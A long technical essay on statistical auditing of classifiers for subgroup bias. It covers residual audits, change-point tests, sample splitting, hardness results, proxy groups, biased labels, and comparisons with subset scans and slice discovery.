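An audit of a fixed black box avoids these complications. The vendor built the classifier before anyone drew the audit sample, so each residual is a known score minus a label, and the auditor has no coefficients to estimate. The auditor also doesn't need to remove the linear part of h. Removing it would be a mistake, because the audit tests one particular classifier, whereas Janková and colleagues test whether a logistic regression could be right for some choice of coefficients. If the vendor's model gives income too much weight in a new population, the auditor should report the linear part of h. The complications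 return if the auditor corrects the classifier and then tests the corrected version on the same data.

### Looking for a change point

Averaging over the whole second half can hide a real subgroup. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?*, propose a test meant for small groups and weak errors. It looks for a point at which the errors stop, after sorting people by how large an error the auditor predicts for them. To find scores that are too high by more than a tolerance, it works as follows (with their residuals converted to the sign used here):

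1. Train one or more models on part of the sample to predict the residual.
2. Sort the test examples from the largest predicted residual down to zero.
3. Go down the list and add up the predicted residual times (actual residual − tolerance).
4. Record the highest point that the running total reaches.

If the model ranks the members of a badly served group first, the running total rises over those members and then levels off or falls.

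Suppose 200 of 2,000 test examples belong to a group whose scores are too high by 0.25. The residual model predicts 0.2 for the group but also, wrongly, 0.1 for everyone else, whose scores are right. With a tolerance of 0.05, each group member adds 0.2 × (0.25 − 0.05) = 0.04 on average, so the running total reaches about 8 after the group's 200 examples. Each of the others then adds 0.1 × (0 − 0.05) = −0.005 on average, and the total ends near −1. A test based on the final total would miss the group, but a test based on the peak would detect it. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.4, chance alone would push the peak above about 4 in only 5% of audits, and here it reaches 8.

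Feng and colleagues get this chance level by simulation. They repeatedly draw new labels as if every score were too high by exactly the tolerance, and recompute the peak each time. With a single split, this keeps the false-alarm rate at or below its target for any sample size, without the normal approximation. The method makes sense only for classifiers that return scores, because a classifier that returns only decisions can fail the audit through noise in the outcomes alone.

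In simulations with ten features, Feng and colleagues audited a logistic regression and a random forest. Their test had the highest power (chance of detecting real errors) in every setting. In some settings, tests that add up residuals had twice the power of tests that sort people into bins. Their test's advantage over one that includes everyone with a positive predicted residual was largest in small samples, where the residual model is least reliable.

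These simulations are weaker evidence about small groups than the paper's aim suggests, because the affected people made up between 30% and 80% of the population. The errors were modest, with tolerances from 0.025 to 0.075. Feng and colleagues also audited two classifiers on real data. The first predicted whether patients would return to a San Francisco hospital within 30 days. Using 2,000 to 8,000 patients, the audit found predicted risks that were too high, and the running total peaked early, which suggests that the errors affected a small group. The second classifier scored comments for toxicity, and its scores were too low. The running total kept rising along most of the list, so these errors were probably widespread.

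The best auditor also depended on the classifier. A random forest was usually best at finding the logistic regression's errors, but a kernel method was usually best for auditing the random forest. The audited forest had already captured most of the patterns another forest could detect, much as a linear classifier leaves few errors that a linear auditor can find.

### How to divide the sample

Using more of the data to learn h gives a better h but leaves less for testing, which makes the standard error larger. *Data-Driven Tuning in Kernel Specification Tests* (2025) found that the split made little difference to the false-alarm rate of a related test, so an auditor can choose the split mainly for power.

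A common default is to use half the data to learn the residual model and half to test it. *Power of masking methods for adaptive testing* (2026) derives the best split for a simple problem in which the auditor learns the averages of many normally distributed quantities. The best share for learning is never more than half and shrinks as the signal gets stronger. If signal and noise are equal in the paper's formula, that share is 41%. Feng and colleagues similarly advise using just enough data to learn a reasonable residual model and keeping the rest for testing. They admit that unknown constants make this hard to apply, and the single-split tests in their simulations kept only 25% of the data for testing. I would start with an even split and change it only if a trial on similar data showed a benefit.

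### Averaging over several splits

The result from a single split also depends on luck, because another random split of the same data could lead to a different conclusion. *P-Values for High-Dimensional Regression* (2008) calls this a "p-value lottery". An auditor who tries several splits and reports only the best one overstates the evidence, perhaps unintentionally.

The paper's simplest remedy is to take the median p-value over many splits and double it. If five splits give 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.20, the combined p-value is 0.024. Doubling is conservative, and Guo and Shah note that such rules can have less power than a single split. Each split also produces its own h, so the combined p-value doesn't refer to a single function. A small combined p-value is evidence that the classifier has some bias, but the auditor still has to decide which group to report.

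An average of T values may not be normally distributed. Guo and Shah give an example that matches a ridge auditor with a large penalty. Let g₁ and g₂ be the averages of residual times features in the two halves. An auditor trained on the first half uses g₁ · x as its test function, and the audit value on the second half is g₁ · g₂. Swapping the halves gives the same value, so the two tests are far from independent, and their average is not normal even in large samples. In the worst case, treating an average of T values as standard normal can double the false-alarm rate. Guo and Shah therefore estimate the distribution of the average by recomputing it on many smaller subsamples.

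*Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (Fava, 2025) proves that averages over splits are approximately normal for a wide range of learning algorithms, as long as the trained models converge to some limit as the sample grows. But the usual confidence intervals can fail in some cases where that limit is a constant. This matters for an audit because, if the classifier has no bias, its residuals contain nothing to learn and a penalised fit to them will tend towards a constant.

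Feng and colleagues use cross-validation, so they can use every example for both learning and testing, and they again simulate the chance level. Their guarantee on the false-alarm rate then holds only for large samples, but in their simulations the rate stayed under control with as few as 100 examples.

### Several auditors and many groups

An auditor who runs three methods (ridge regression, a tree and a kernel method) on three groups (everyone, people with high scores and people with low scores) runs nine tests. The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each p-value has to be at most 0.05/9, or about 0.0056. The bank's p-value of 0.002 would pass with up to 25 tests.

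This correction is too strict because these tests overlap. It is better to use the largest result as the test statistic and simulate how large it gets by chance, as both Feng and colleagues and Shah and Bühlmann do. In one of Shah and Bühlmann's examples, with data on 442 diabetes patients, a standard test for missing interactions and curves gave a p-value of about 10%. A test combining 100 penalty settings of the lasso gave a p-value below 1%, even after accounting for the 100 attempts. The auditor can also compare methods by cross-validation within the first half and test only the winner, which requires no correction. Feng and colleagues prefer to test several methods, because cross-validation on a small sample often picks a poor one.

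A tree raises a further question, since the auditor usually wants to know which of its leaves are biased. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, provide confidence bounds that hold for all groups in a collection at once. They use the *bootstrap*, which imitates new samples by redrawing from the existing one:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the test data, with replacement.
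2. For every group, compute how far its average error has moved from the original estimate, in units that allow for the group's size.
3. Record the largest movement across all groups.
4. Repeat many times, and take the level that the largest movement exceeds in only 5% of the draws. This determines the margin for every group.

Estimates for overlapping groups rise and fall together in these draws, so the margin is no wider than necessary. The method also works for some infinite collections of groups, such as all age ranges, but it needs a reasonably large sample. In one simulation, bounds meant to hold in 90% of runs held in only 81% to 85% with 100 to 400 examples, and in about 88% with 800 or more.

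Cherian and Candès recommend this strict standard for certifying that groups are served well. They consider a false alarm less harmful than a false certificate, so when flagging groups they limit only the *false discovery rate*, the expected proportion of flags that are wrong. Suppose a tree has eight leaves with p-values of 0.002, 0.011, 0.03 and five above 0.1, and the auditor accepts a false discovery rate of 10%. The standard procedure sorts the p-values and compares the k-th smallest with k × 0.1/8. The first three are below their limits of 0.0125, 0.025 and 0.0375, so the auditor flags three leaves. Comparing every p-value with 0.1/8 would have flagged only two.

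They applied this to COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending, with records of 6,781 defendants. They looked for groups with false-positive rates at least 5 points above average and flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. For cases with too many possible groups to list, they suggest growing a regression tree on one half of the data and testing its leaves on the other half. This is the split-sample test with one result per leaf.

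### What a failure and a pass establish

A significant result is evidence that the classifier is biased on the population the audit sample came from, but it doesn't show whether the classifier is biased on other populations. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, about five in every hundred unbiased classifiers will fail the test. A regulator who audits many classifiers should therefore repeat a failed test on new data before acting.

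A pass shows only that this auditor found nothing with this sample. The table gives the chance of a significant result for classifiers that really are biased, using 1,000 test examples, the 5% level and the bank's standard deviation of 0.4:

| Subgroup share | Bias | h matches the group exactly | h covers half of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.12 | 89% | 65% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 34% | 22% |
| 2% | 0.12 | 36% | 23% |

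In the last two rows, the biased classifier is more likely to pass than to fail, even if the auditor finds exactly the right group. A larger sample would help reveal these errors, but others would stay hidden at any sample size.

Zhou and colleagues test separately for a pass and a failure, and they treat a pass as a statement about the auditor's strategy, not about the system. In their simulations, auditors with a fixed sampling plan often passed a system that did worse on chemistry questions. They also prove that no valid test can usefully declare a pass before the auditor has used up a search budget set in advance, though a test can declare a failure at any time.

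An auditor can measure how strong the evidence from a pass is by planting an error, for example by raising the scores of a known group by 0.1, and rerunning the whole procedure, including the training of h. If the auditor finds the planted error in nine out of ten random splits, a pass is fair evidence against errors of that size in similar groups. It is almost no evidence if the auditor finds the planted error in only two of the ten.

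## Which errors can the audit not find?

The auditor cannot find some errors however many labelled examples it has. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it will miss mistakes that take too much computation to find or that depend on information it lacks. The labels can also be wrong, and a vendor who knows how the audit works can design a classifier to pass it.

### Searching a large class

The number of labelled examples the audit needs grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, but the time to check the groups one by one grows in proportion to the number of groups. With 50 yes-or-no features, a conjunction can require a yes for each feature, require a no, or ignore it, which gives 3⁵⁰ groups, or about 7 × 10²³. By the earlier formula, about 88,000 examples are enough to find a 2% group with a bias of 0.1, but checking every group at a billion per second would take about 23 million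 years. Many of these groups are too small to matter, but even long conjunctions can describe large groups when most people share most features, such as having no bankruptcy.

The auditor therefore needs a method that finds a good test without trying every one. Learning theorists call this problem *weak agnostic learning*. A weak agnostic learner for a class C receives examples with labels between −1 and 1. If some function in C has an average product with the labels above a threshold ρ, the learner returns a function h, not necessarily in C, whose average product with the labels is above a smaller threshold τ.

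When the labels are the residuals, the average product is the audit value. If any test in C has an audit value above ρ, the learner returns a function with an audit value above τ. So a classifier that passes this audit at tolerance τ is multiaccurate for C at tolerance ρ.

Conversely, an efficient auditor for C that works for every classifier is also an efficient weak agnostic learner for C. To learn labels y that are 0 or 1, one can audit the classifier that gives everyone a score of 1/2. Its residual is −1/2 for label 1 and +1/2 for label 0, so any function that correlates with the residual predicts the labels once its sign is reversed.

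Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove this equivalence for multicalibration, where the first direction takes a few more steps:

1. Choose a score level and shift all the scores there until they are right on average.
2. Label each input at that level with half its residual, and every other input with 0.
3. Run the learner on these labels and again on their negatives. If some group in C has a large bias at that level, one of the runs returns a function h that correlates with the residual.
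4. Move the scores at that level against h. This brings them closer to the true probabilities, so the procedure can't go on forever.

The learner has to detect very weak correlations. With a tolerance of 0.1 within each group, score levels 0.1 wide, and groups as small as 5% of the population, ρ can be at most 0.000025.

### What the hardness results imply

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* proves a similar equivalence, with the classifier's decisions as the labels, for a different criterion that compares the rate of positive decisions in a group with the rate in the whole population. If half of all decisions are positive, the group's share of the population times the disparity equals the absolute value of the audit value for a constant score of 1/2 on these labels. Hardness results for one problem therefore apply to the other.

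The paper uses this link to apply hardness results from learning theory to auditing. These results cover conjunctions and *halfspaces*, where a halfspace is the group of people whose weighted sum of features exceeds some threshold. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can solve the auditing problem for these classes on every population in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

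Ridge regression is fast, but it doesn't get around this result, because it searches linear functions instead of halfspaces. Suppose a feature takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and the average residuals there are −0.2, +0.4, −0.4 and +0.2. The feature has no correlation with the residual, so a linear fit finds nothing. Yet the people with the value 2 form a halfspace that contains 25% of the population and has an average residual of 0.2. A decision tree can easily find such a group when there is one feature, but not when membership depends on a weighted sum of fifty features.

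Because auditing is computationally hard for these classes, no fast auditor can guarantee that it would find a biased group if there were one. Passing a fast audit therefore doesn't prove that no such group exists. This hardness doesn't limit what a failed audit can prove.

Fast auditors may still work well in practice. The theorems show only that some populations are hard to audit, and those may be very different from a bank's applicants. The equivalence also holds for each population separately, so a method that can learn the class on a particular data set can also audit over that class on the same data. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* points out that boosting and logistic regression often succeed at learning problems that are hard in the worst case. Kim and colleagues conclude from their experiments that auditors can often identify a classifier's errors efficiently. But an experiment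 with a fast auditor can't show how many errors the auditor missed.

### Does it help if the features are well behaved?

*Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) studies whether auditing gets easier when the features are independent standard normal variables. It uses the same criterion of equal rates of positive decisions.

Their positive result covers halfspaces with a threshold of zero, which contain exactly half of the population, so it doesn't cover minorities. For any fixed ε, their algorithm finds a group whose disparity is within 2ε of the largest, in time polynomial in the number of features. But the number of examples it needs is the number of features raised to a power that grows as ε shrinks, so the result matters mainly in principle. Even if that power were only 1/ε, an audit with 20 features and ε = 0.1 would need 20¹⁰ examples, or about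 10 trillion.

For halfspaces with any threshold, Hsu and colleagues prove that auditing remains hard if "learning with errors", a standard problem in cryptography, is hard. Their construction computes a weighted sum of each person's features using secret weights, adds a little noise and divides the possible values into narrow stripes. Decisions alternate between positive and negative across the stripes. A halfspace with its edge in the right place has a disparity roughly proportional to the width of a stripe, because the stripes beyond the edge mostly cancel. Without the secret weights, no fast algorithm can distinguish the decisions from coin flips. So a fast auditor can't detect whether an unfair group exists, even if it may return functions from outside the class.

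An auditor could instead search for a group with an integer programming solver. Hsu and colleagues warn against treating a failed search as proof of fairness, because rounding errors and search shortcuts can make such solvers miss solutions that exist.

### Links to robust learning and multicalibration

Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, connects multiaccuracy to learning from partly corrupted labels. Suppose some rule in C gives the true labels, and an adversary changes a fraction η of them to produce the labels y. Let c(x) be +1 where the true label is 1 and −1 elsewhere. The average of c(x) · (2y − 1) is then 1 − 2η. If f is multiaccurate for C with tolerance α, replacing y with f(x) changes this average by at most 2α. Predicting 1 with probability f(x), and 0 otherwise, therefore disagrees with the true label at most η + α of the time.

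Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz showed in 2002 that deterministic learners can't guarantee an error below 2η. Blanc shows that randomized decisions lower the optimal error to η. Reaching this optimal error is equivalent to achieving multiaccuracy, apart from a slight weakening of the learner's guarantee. So making a classifier multiaccurate is about as hard as learning optimally from corrupted labels.

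Measuring multicalibration can be harder than achieving it. Suppose a classifier has m different scores. Each test in C has an audit value at each score, and the multicalibration error is the largest sum of the absolute values of these audit values for any one test. The auditor doesn't know in advance which audit values are positive, so Okoroafor's method tries all 2ᵐ combinations of signs, searching C once for each. That takes 1,024 searches for ten scores and about 10³⁰ for a hundred.

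Okoroafor also proves that approximating a given classifier's error to within a small fixed percentage is NP-hard for some classes, even though an algorithm can search those classes in linear time. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known efficient solution. However, an algorithm can efficiently learn a new multicalibrated predictor for the same classes.

An auditor can avoid this problem by measuring *swap multicalibration*, which allows a different test at each score and takes only 2m searches. The swap error is never smaller than the ordinary multicalibration error, so a classifier with a low swap error also has a low ordinary error. Auditing for multiaccuracy avoids the problem too, because one search finds the largest audit value when the class contains the negation of each test.

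### Groups that the features don't describe

Suppose that 10% of loan applicants recently moved to the country and their scores are too low by 0.27 on average, while everyone else's are too high by 0.03. If nothing in the records is related to who moved, the average residual is zero for every combination of recorded facts. Every test function then has a population audit value of zero, so the audit cannot find these errors even with more labels or a better algorithm.

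When a feature is only weakly related to membership in a group, the audit can use it to find only part of the group's error. For example, if 30% of the newcomers and 10% of the others have a prepaid phone, the scores of people with prepaid phones are too low by 0.045 on average, which is a sixth of the newcomers' bias.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues mention the extreme case in which the data record only whether each person belongs to a disadvantaged group. A classifier that gave every member the group's average score would then pass any audit, although some members are much more likely to repay a loan than others. The remedy is to record more about each person. The choice of image features matters for the same reason when auditing a face classifier.

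Sometimes the missing fact is available in another data set. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* considers an auditor who has features and labels but doesn't know who belongs to a group. Someone else has features and group membership, but no labels. They train a *proxy*, a function ĝ(x) that guesses membership from the features, and tell the auditor its error rate e. Let g be true membership and M the classifier's average squared residual. Then

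size of the audit value of g ≤ size of the audit value of ĝ + min(e, √(M · e)).

The two audit values differ by the average of (g − ĝ(x)) · (f(x) − y). This product is zero when the proxy is right and at most 1 in size when it is wrong, so the difference is at most e, the proxy's error rate. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the difference is also at most √(M · e), where M is the classifier's average squared residual. This second limit is smaller when M is less than e.

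If a group makes up 20% of the population and its proxy has an error rate of 0.02 and an audit value of 0.01, the true audit value is at most 0.03 and the group's bias is at most 0.15. Small groups need much more accurate proxies to get a useful bound. In census data on Californians' incomes with race removed, the proxy for black women was wrong for 2.7% of people. If black women are about 3% of that sample, a proxy that assigned nobody to the group would be almost as accurate. Even if the proxy's audit value were zero, the bound on the true audit value would be 0.027, which would allow a bias of 0.9.

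The experiments used the same approach to limit the multicalibration error of decision trees on the true groups, before and after correcting the trees on the proxy groups:

| Data | Missing facts | Bound before | Bound after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Race | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Public health insurance | Sex | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Chest X-rays | Race and sex | 0.42 | 0.13 |

The correction clearly improved these bounds. Two other classifiers for the X-rays, a logistic regression and a neural network, already had errors of only about 0.03 on the proxy groups, but their bounds were still 0.11 and 0.12. Most of each bound came from the proxies' mistakes, so correcting the classifiers further would barely have helped. These bounds are averages over the whole population, so a bound of 0.12 allows any amount of bias in a group that makes up less than 12% of it.

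A high bound also doesn't show that the classifier is biased, since the proxy may be poor. A proxy is a function of the recorded features, so any auditor whose function class contains it can already test it. The method adds a bound on the errors that the proxy misses.

### People missing from the sample

Kim and colleagues assume that the audit distribution includes enough people from every important subgroup. A random sample of 855 people has a 43% chance of containing nobody from a group that makes up 0.1% of that distribution. The test function still assigns values to members of such a group, but the auditor has no labels to check those values against. Giving rare groups more weight helps only if the sample contains some of their members.

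Past decisions can systematically remove people from the sample. Of the eight loan applicants in the earlier example, the classifier would have granted a loan only to H, so a bank that followed its decisions would have learned only H's label. The bank's data would never have shown the errors on the self-employed, because the bank would have refused all three of them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues raise a similar concern about groups that received few loans in the past. The bank could get the missing labels by granting some loans at random, but some of those borrowers would default.

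### Labels that are themselves biased

An audit treats the recorded label as the truth. If the records are systematically wrong for a group, then

measured bias = true bias + (true rate of label 1 − recorded rate of label 1).

Suppose 30% of a group have a disease, but doctors have diagnosed only 20%, and the audit uses these diagnoses as labels. A classifier that gives the group an average score of 0.3 matches the true rate, but the audit measures a bias of +0.1, and a correction would lower the scores. A classifier that reproduces the underdiagnosis, with an average score of 0.2, passes the audit.

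The audit data can't reveal this problem, because a group with more undiagnosed disease can have exactly the same records as a healthier group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that this limitation applies to every criterion based only on features, predictions and outcomes. They call unfair data the most important aspect of algorithmic fairness that multicalibration doesn't address. They aim only to prevent the discrimination that an algorithm adds when it learns from data.

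This narrower aim is enough when the labels are reliable. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a company that predicts genetic disorders such as Tay-Sachs disease, which is more common among Ashkenazi Jews. Lowering the predicted risk for Ashkenazi Jews to match everyone else's would be a mistake. Multicalibration requires accurate predictions for both groups, even if their false-positive rates then differ.

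Blanc's result limits the total error if the true rule belongs to the class. If 2% of the labels are wrong, a multiaccurate classifier's randomized decisions are wrong for at most 2% of the population, plus the tolerance. But those mistakes could all fall on a single minority that makes up 2% of the population. To check for this, an auditor needs better labels from outside the records, which could come from having doctors examine a random sample from each group.

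### Classifiers built to pass

Multiaccuracy requires no assumptions about how the classifier was produced, so Kim and colleagues say it also protects against deliberate discrimination. If any test in C has an audit value above the tolerance, an auditor that searches C thoroughly will find a violation, intended or not.

For example, suppose a lender wants to refuse everyone in a group that makes up 20% of applicants. In this group, 40% have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 10% chance. The lender can tell the two kinds of applicant apart with its own model, but it gives every member the group's average, 0.42. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe this as a way to discriminate while satisfying calibration. The group's indicator has an audit value of zero, and splitting the scores at 1/2 reveals nothing, because every member's score is below 1/2. Yet the scores are too low by 0.48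 for the members likely to repay and too high by 0.32 for the rest.

The auditor can expose this with a test that separates the two kinds of members only slightly better than chance. Let the test be −1 for members it classifies as likely to repay, +1 for the other members and 0 outside the group. If it classifies a fraction p of each kind correctly, its audit value is

0.2 × (0.4 × 0.48 + 0.6 × 0.32) × (2p − 1) = 0.0768 × (2p − 1).

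This exceeds a tolerance of 0.01 once p is above about 57%.

If no test in C does better than guessing, the classifier passes the audit even though the lender refuses the whole group. A lender who knows C can exploit this by scoring members only on patterns that tests in C can detect and ignoring any other information its model could use. The resulting classifier is multiaccurate for C, so more labels won't expose the problem, though a richer class of tests might.

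The class of groups the audit checks can't include every possible group. If it did, one could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the group of people it misclassifies, as *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* points out.

The protection within the class also depends on how the auditor runs the audit. A vendor who knows which labelled examples are in the audit sample can give them perfect scores and pass. A vendor can also answer the auditor's queries with one classifier and serve customers with another. The auditor can't detect this switch through those queries alone.

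## How does it compare with other ways of finding failing subgroups?

The main alternatives to a residual audit differ from it in what they search for, what the auditor must have, and what they return:

| Method | Searches for | Auditor must have | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual audit | A function that correlates with the signed residual | Features, scores, labels | A ranking of inputs, or leaf rules |
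| Fixed-group table | Nothing, because the auditor names the groups | Group membership, decisions, labels | An error rate for each group |
| False-positive-rate auditor | A group with an unusual false-positive rate | Protected features such as race and sex, decisions, labels | One group, defined by a weighted sum |
| Subset scan | The group whose labels depart most from its scores | Categorical features, scores, labels | One group, as a list of feature values, with a p-value |
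| Slice discovery | Clusters of similar examples with many errors | Embeddings, predictions, labels | Several clusters, sometimes with a description |
| Bias bounty | A group for which someone has a better model | Participants and many held-out labels | The group and an improved classifier |

### Tables for groups chosen in advance

The simplest method is to list the groups, find out who belongs to each and compute their error rates, as Buolamwini and Gebru did. Because the auditor doesn't have to search for groups, this method needs fewer labels, about 7,200 instead of 22,000 in the earlier example of a 2% group with a bias of 0.1. It can also reveal errors in groups that the recorded features don't describe. For example, a bank that asks applicants whether they recently moved to the country can directly measure the classifier's bias on newcomers, while a residual audit of its existing records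 would miss it.

Determining which texts belong to a group can be expensive. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) tests SemSlicer, a tool that uses a language model to decide which examples fit a written description. Error rates computed from these groupings flagged all seven groups known to be weak and one not known to be weak.

A table misses groups that nobody listed. Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, give an example from COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending. They found its predictions well calibrated when they compared defendants under 25 with older ones. But among men with at most five prior offenses, the older men reoffended less often than younger men with similar risk scores, which a table by age would not have shown.

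For race, a simple table was almost as informative as a search. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated 42% of black defendants as high-risk, compared with 20% of other defendants. The search singled out black men, at 44% compared with 19% for other men.

### The false-positive-rate auditor

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* searches for a group whose false-positive rate differs from the overall rate. It measures a violation as

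(fraction of the population in the group with label 0) × |group's false-positive rate − overall rate|.

Among people with label 0, the residual of a yes-or-no decision is the decision itself, so this search resembles a residual audit of those people alone. The paper's software, GerryFair, uses linear regression on the features to predict how far each decision lies above or below the overall rate. It then returns either everyone with a positive predicted difference or everyone with a negative one. The auditor doesn't need to see the classifier's other features.

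This method finds unequal error rates that a residual audit does not flag. In the earlier rain example, the forecasts for cities A and B were both right on average. Rounding them to yes-or-no decisions produces a false alarm on every dry day in A and none in B, so the false-positive rates are 100% and 0%. Boxer and colleagues saw the same effect in simulations when they raised a group's true rate of label 1 and its scores together. Scans that compared people with the same label flagged the group, although its scores were still well calibrated.

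The reverse can also happen. Suppose a classifier wrongly accepts 20% of the people with label 0 and wrongly refuses 20% of those with label 1, in each of two groups:

| Group | Label 1 | Positive decisions | Bias | Positive decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% | 0 | 20% |
| Second | 10% | 26% | +0.16 | 69% |

The false positive and false negative rates are equal across the groups, so comparing them reveals no problem. A residual audit shows that the classifier accepts far too many people in the second group.

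### The subset scan

Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, search for a group defined by a set of permitted values for each feature, such as "unemployed or self-employed, and aged 18 to 25". Four features with five values each define 31⁴ = 923,521 such groups. The scan avoids checking them all:

1. Start with every value of every feature permitted.
2. Choose one feature, hold the others fixed, and find the set of its values that gives the highest score. The form of the score makes it possible to do this by checking a number of sets proportional to the number of values, instead of every combination.
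3. Repeat with the other features until the score stops rising.
4. To get a p-value, simulate new labels as if the classifier's scores were correct, rerun the whole search, and compare the best scores.

Boxer and colleagues also restart the search from random groups, which helps it escape poor solutions. Restarts should let a scan find the XOR pattern that linear auditors miss and greedy trees often miss, because once a random start has fixed one of the two features, the best value of the other is easy to find.

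The score compares two explanations of the group's labels: that the classifier's odds are right, or that all of them are wrong by the same factor. For small biases, it is approximately

m · b² / (2σ²),

where m is the number of sampled members, b the bias and σ the standard deviation of their residuals. An audit value multiplies the group's share by b instead of b², so it gives more weight to size. In the ridge regression example, group A was 5% of the population with a bias of 0.4, and group B was 40% with a bias of 0.1. With 1,000 examples and σ = 0.4, the formula gives about 25 for A and 12.5 for B. The audit values, 0.02 and 0.04, rank them the other way round.

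A residual audit can miss important errors in a small group. In credit data, Zhang and Neill found 825 borrowers, 1.7% of the total, whose average predicted risk of delinquency was 90% when the actual rate was 79%. The audit value is only about 0.002, so an audit with a tolerance of 0.01 would pass the classifier. But 470 of these borrowers were among the 496 that the classifier ranked as riskiest, the top 1%, and only 286 of them would have stayed there after a correction.

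### Does searching so many groups overfit?

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* objects that Zhang and Neill try to audit all possible subgroups, which creates a severe multiple-testing problem and risks overfitting. This is only partly right, because Zhang and Neill's simulated searches account for the number of groups, so the p-value is a fair test of whether the classifier has any bias. The number of labels needed also stays manageable, since going from four features to twenty, with five values each, would multiply it by about five.

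But the p-value doesn't show that the reported group or its estimated bias is accurate. When Zhang and Neill held out half of their data, the significant groups were still biased in the same direction, but less so. One of the groups they found in the COMPAS data also looks overfitted. It consists of 202 women charged with misdemeanors whose risk scores were 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10, and it is hard to see why a real bias would skip the scores in between.

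### Comparisons between scans and residual audits

Zhang and Neill compared their scan with a lasso regression on the residuals, which is a residual audit with a linear auditor. The lasso could use combinations of two, three or four feature values. They added a bias to 100 examples, large enough to increase a probability from 0.5 to about 0.82, and set both methods to raise a false alarm 5% of the time.

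The lasso did better when all 100 examples shared one combination of two or three values. When the bias was spread over several related combinations, the scan detected it about 60% of the time and the lasso about 25%. With eight combinations of three values, the scan recovered about 75% of the biased examples and the lasso about 35%. About 80% of the examples the scan flagged were truly biased, compared with about 45% for the lasso. The scan did better in these cases because it pools related combinations into one group, while the lasso has to find each one separately.

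Boxer and colleagues tested Multiaccuracy Boost itself. They extended the scan to compare members of a protected class with similar people outside it, then planted biases in 100 data sets based on COMPAS. They measured the overlap between the planted group and the group each method returned, dividing the number of people in both by the number in either. All four versions of their scan did better than Multiaccuracy Boost and GerryFair. Multiaccuracy Boost came close only when the bias affected the whole protected class.

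This result is weak evidence of how well a residual audit's test function locates a group. Boxer and colleagues selected every member of the protected class in the part of the data on which the function had been fitted, rather than the inputs the function ranked highest. That part was either everyone or everyone on one side of the split at 1/2. If a bias affects a quarter of the protected class, returning the whole class gives an overlap of 0.25 however good the function is. They also set negative residuals to zero when choosing between the parts, so noise in the labels no longer averaged out. They acknowledge that Multiaccuracy Boost was designed to find errors for correction, not necessarily to locate groups accurately.

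### Slice discovery

Slice discovery methods for images and text usually start from *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar inputs have similar numbers. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) divides the examples into 25 clusters using their embeddings, labels and predictions together. It keeps the clusters in which the predicted and actual label frequencies differ most. For two classes, this difference is twice the size of the subgroup bias. To describe a cluster, it finds the phrase whose embedding best matches what distinguishes the cluster from the rest of its class.

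They tested the method on 1,235 combinations of a data set, a classifier and a planted weakness. There were three kinds of weakness:

- *Rare slices* are subclasses that make up 1% to 10% of their class.
- *Noisy-label slices* have wrong labels for 1% to 30% of their examples.
- *Correlation slices* contain the exceptions to a pattern the classifier relies on, such as collapsed lungs without the chest drain that usually treats them.

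The benchmark score is the fraction of a cluster's ten top-ranked examples that belong to the planted slice. On rare and noisy-label slices in natural images, Eyuboglu and colleagues' method scored 0.639, 105% above the runner-up, a clustering method called George. The ridge-based residual audit was also in this comparison, so it scored at most about 0.31. All the methods used the same embeddings, so better features can't explain the difference. The audit probably scored lower because a linear function ranks examples at the edge of the embedding space highest, while a rare subclass may form a compact cluster in the middle.

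The best method for finding correlation slices in natural images was to sort examples into true and false positives and negatives. These slices put a residual audit at a disadvantage because membership depends on the label. If 80% of the X-rays with chest drains show a collapsed lung, the planted slice includes only the other 20%. An auditor that recognizes drains perfectly but can't judge the lungs would then score about 0.2. Sorting by type of error uses the label, which helps here but prevents it from identifying the slice among new, unlabelled X-rays.

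The ridge-based audit in this benchmark also ignored the sign of the residual. When the Domino toolkit looks for more than one slice and a round selects the fit to all examples, it lowers nearly all the scores before the next round, including those that are already too low. A signed audit might therefore rank higher, but the benchmark doesn't show by how much.

The results are more useful for choosing an auditor's features. With trained classifiers on natural images, embeddings from separate networks scored nearly 15 percentage points higher than the classifier's own last layer. This supports Kim and colleagues' suspicion that a classifier's layers may lack the information needed to describe its errors. The gap was much smaller on correlation slices, probably because a classifier that relies on a correlated feature, such as a chest drain, has to represent it.

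Three newer benchmarks leave open how a residual audit ranks, since none lists the ridge-based audit among its competitors. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) uses 886 settings and usually ranks its own method, MCSD, first, followed by Domino, Spotlight and PlaneSpot. *CB-SLICE* (2026) compares its method with Domino, George, HiBug2, Spotlight and ordinary clustering. *GH-ESD* also uses Domino as a baseline, along with several newer methods.

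Many slice discovery methods ignore the direction of errors. This lets them find groups in which opposite errors cancel, but they also flag groups that are merely hard to predict. For example, PlaneSpot ranks clusters by their error rate times the number of errors, according to *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023).

### Slices in tables

SliceLine similarly searches tabular data for combinations of features with high error. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) used it in a controlled test of language models and found a combination of two properties with an 88% error rate. Adding a third property raised the rate to 95%. The paper treats these combinations as candidates and warns that a long combination is not separate evidence that each of its properties explains an error.

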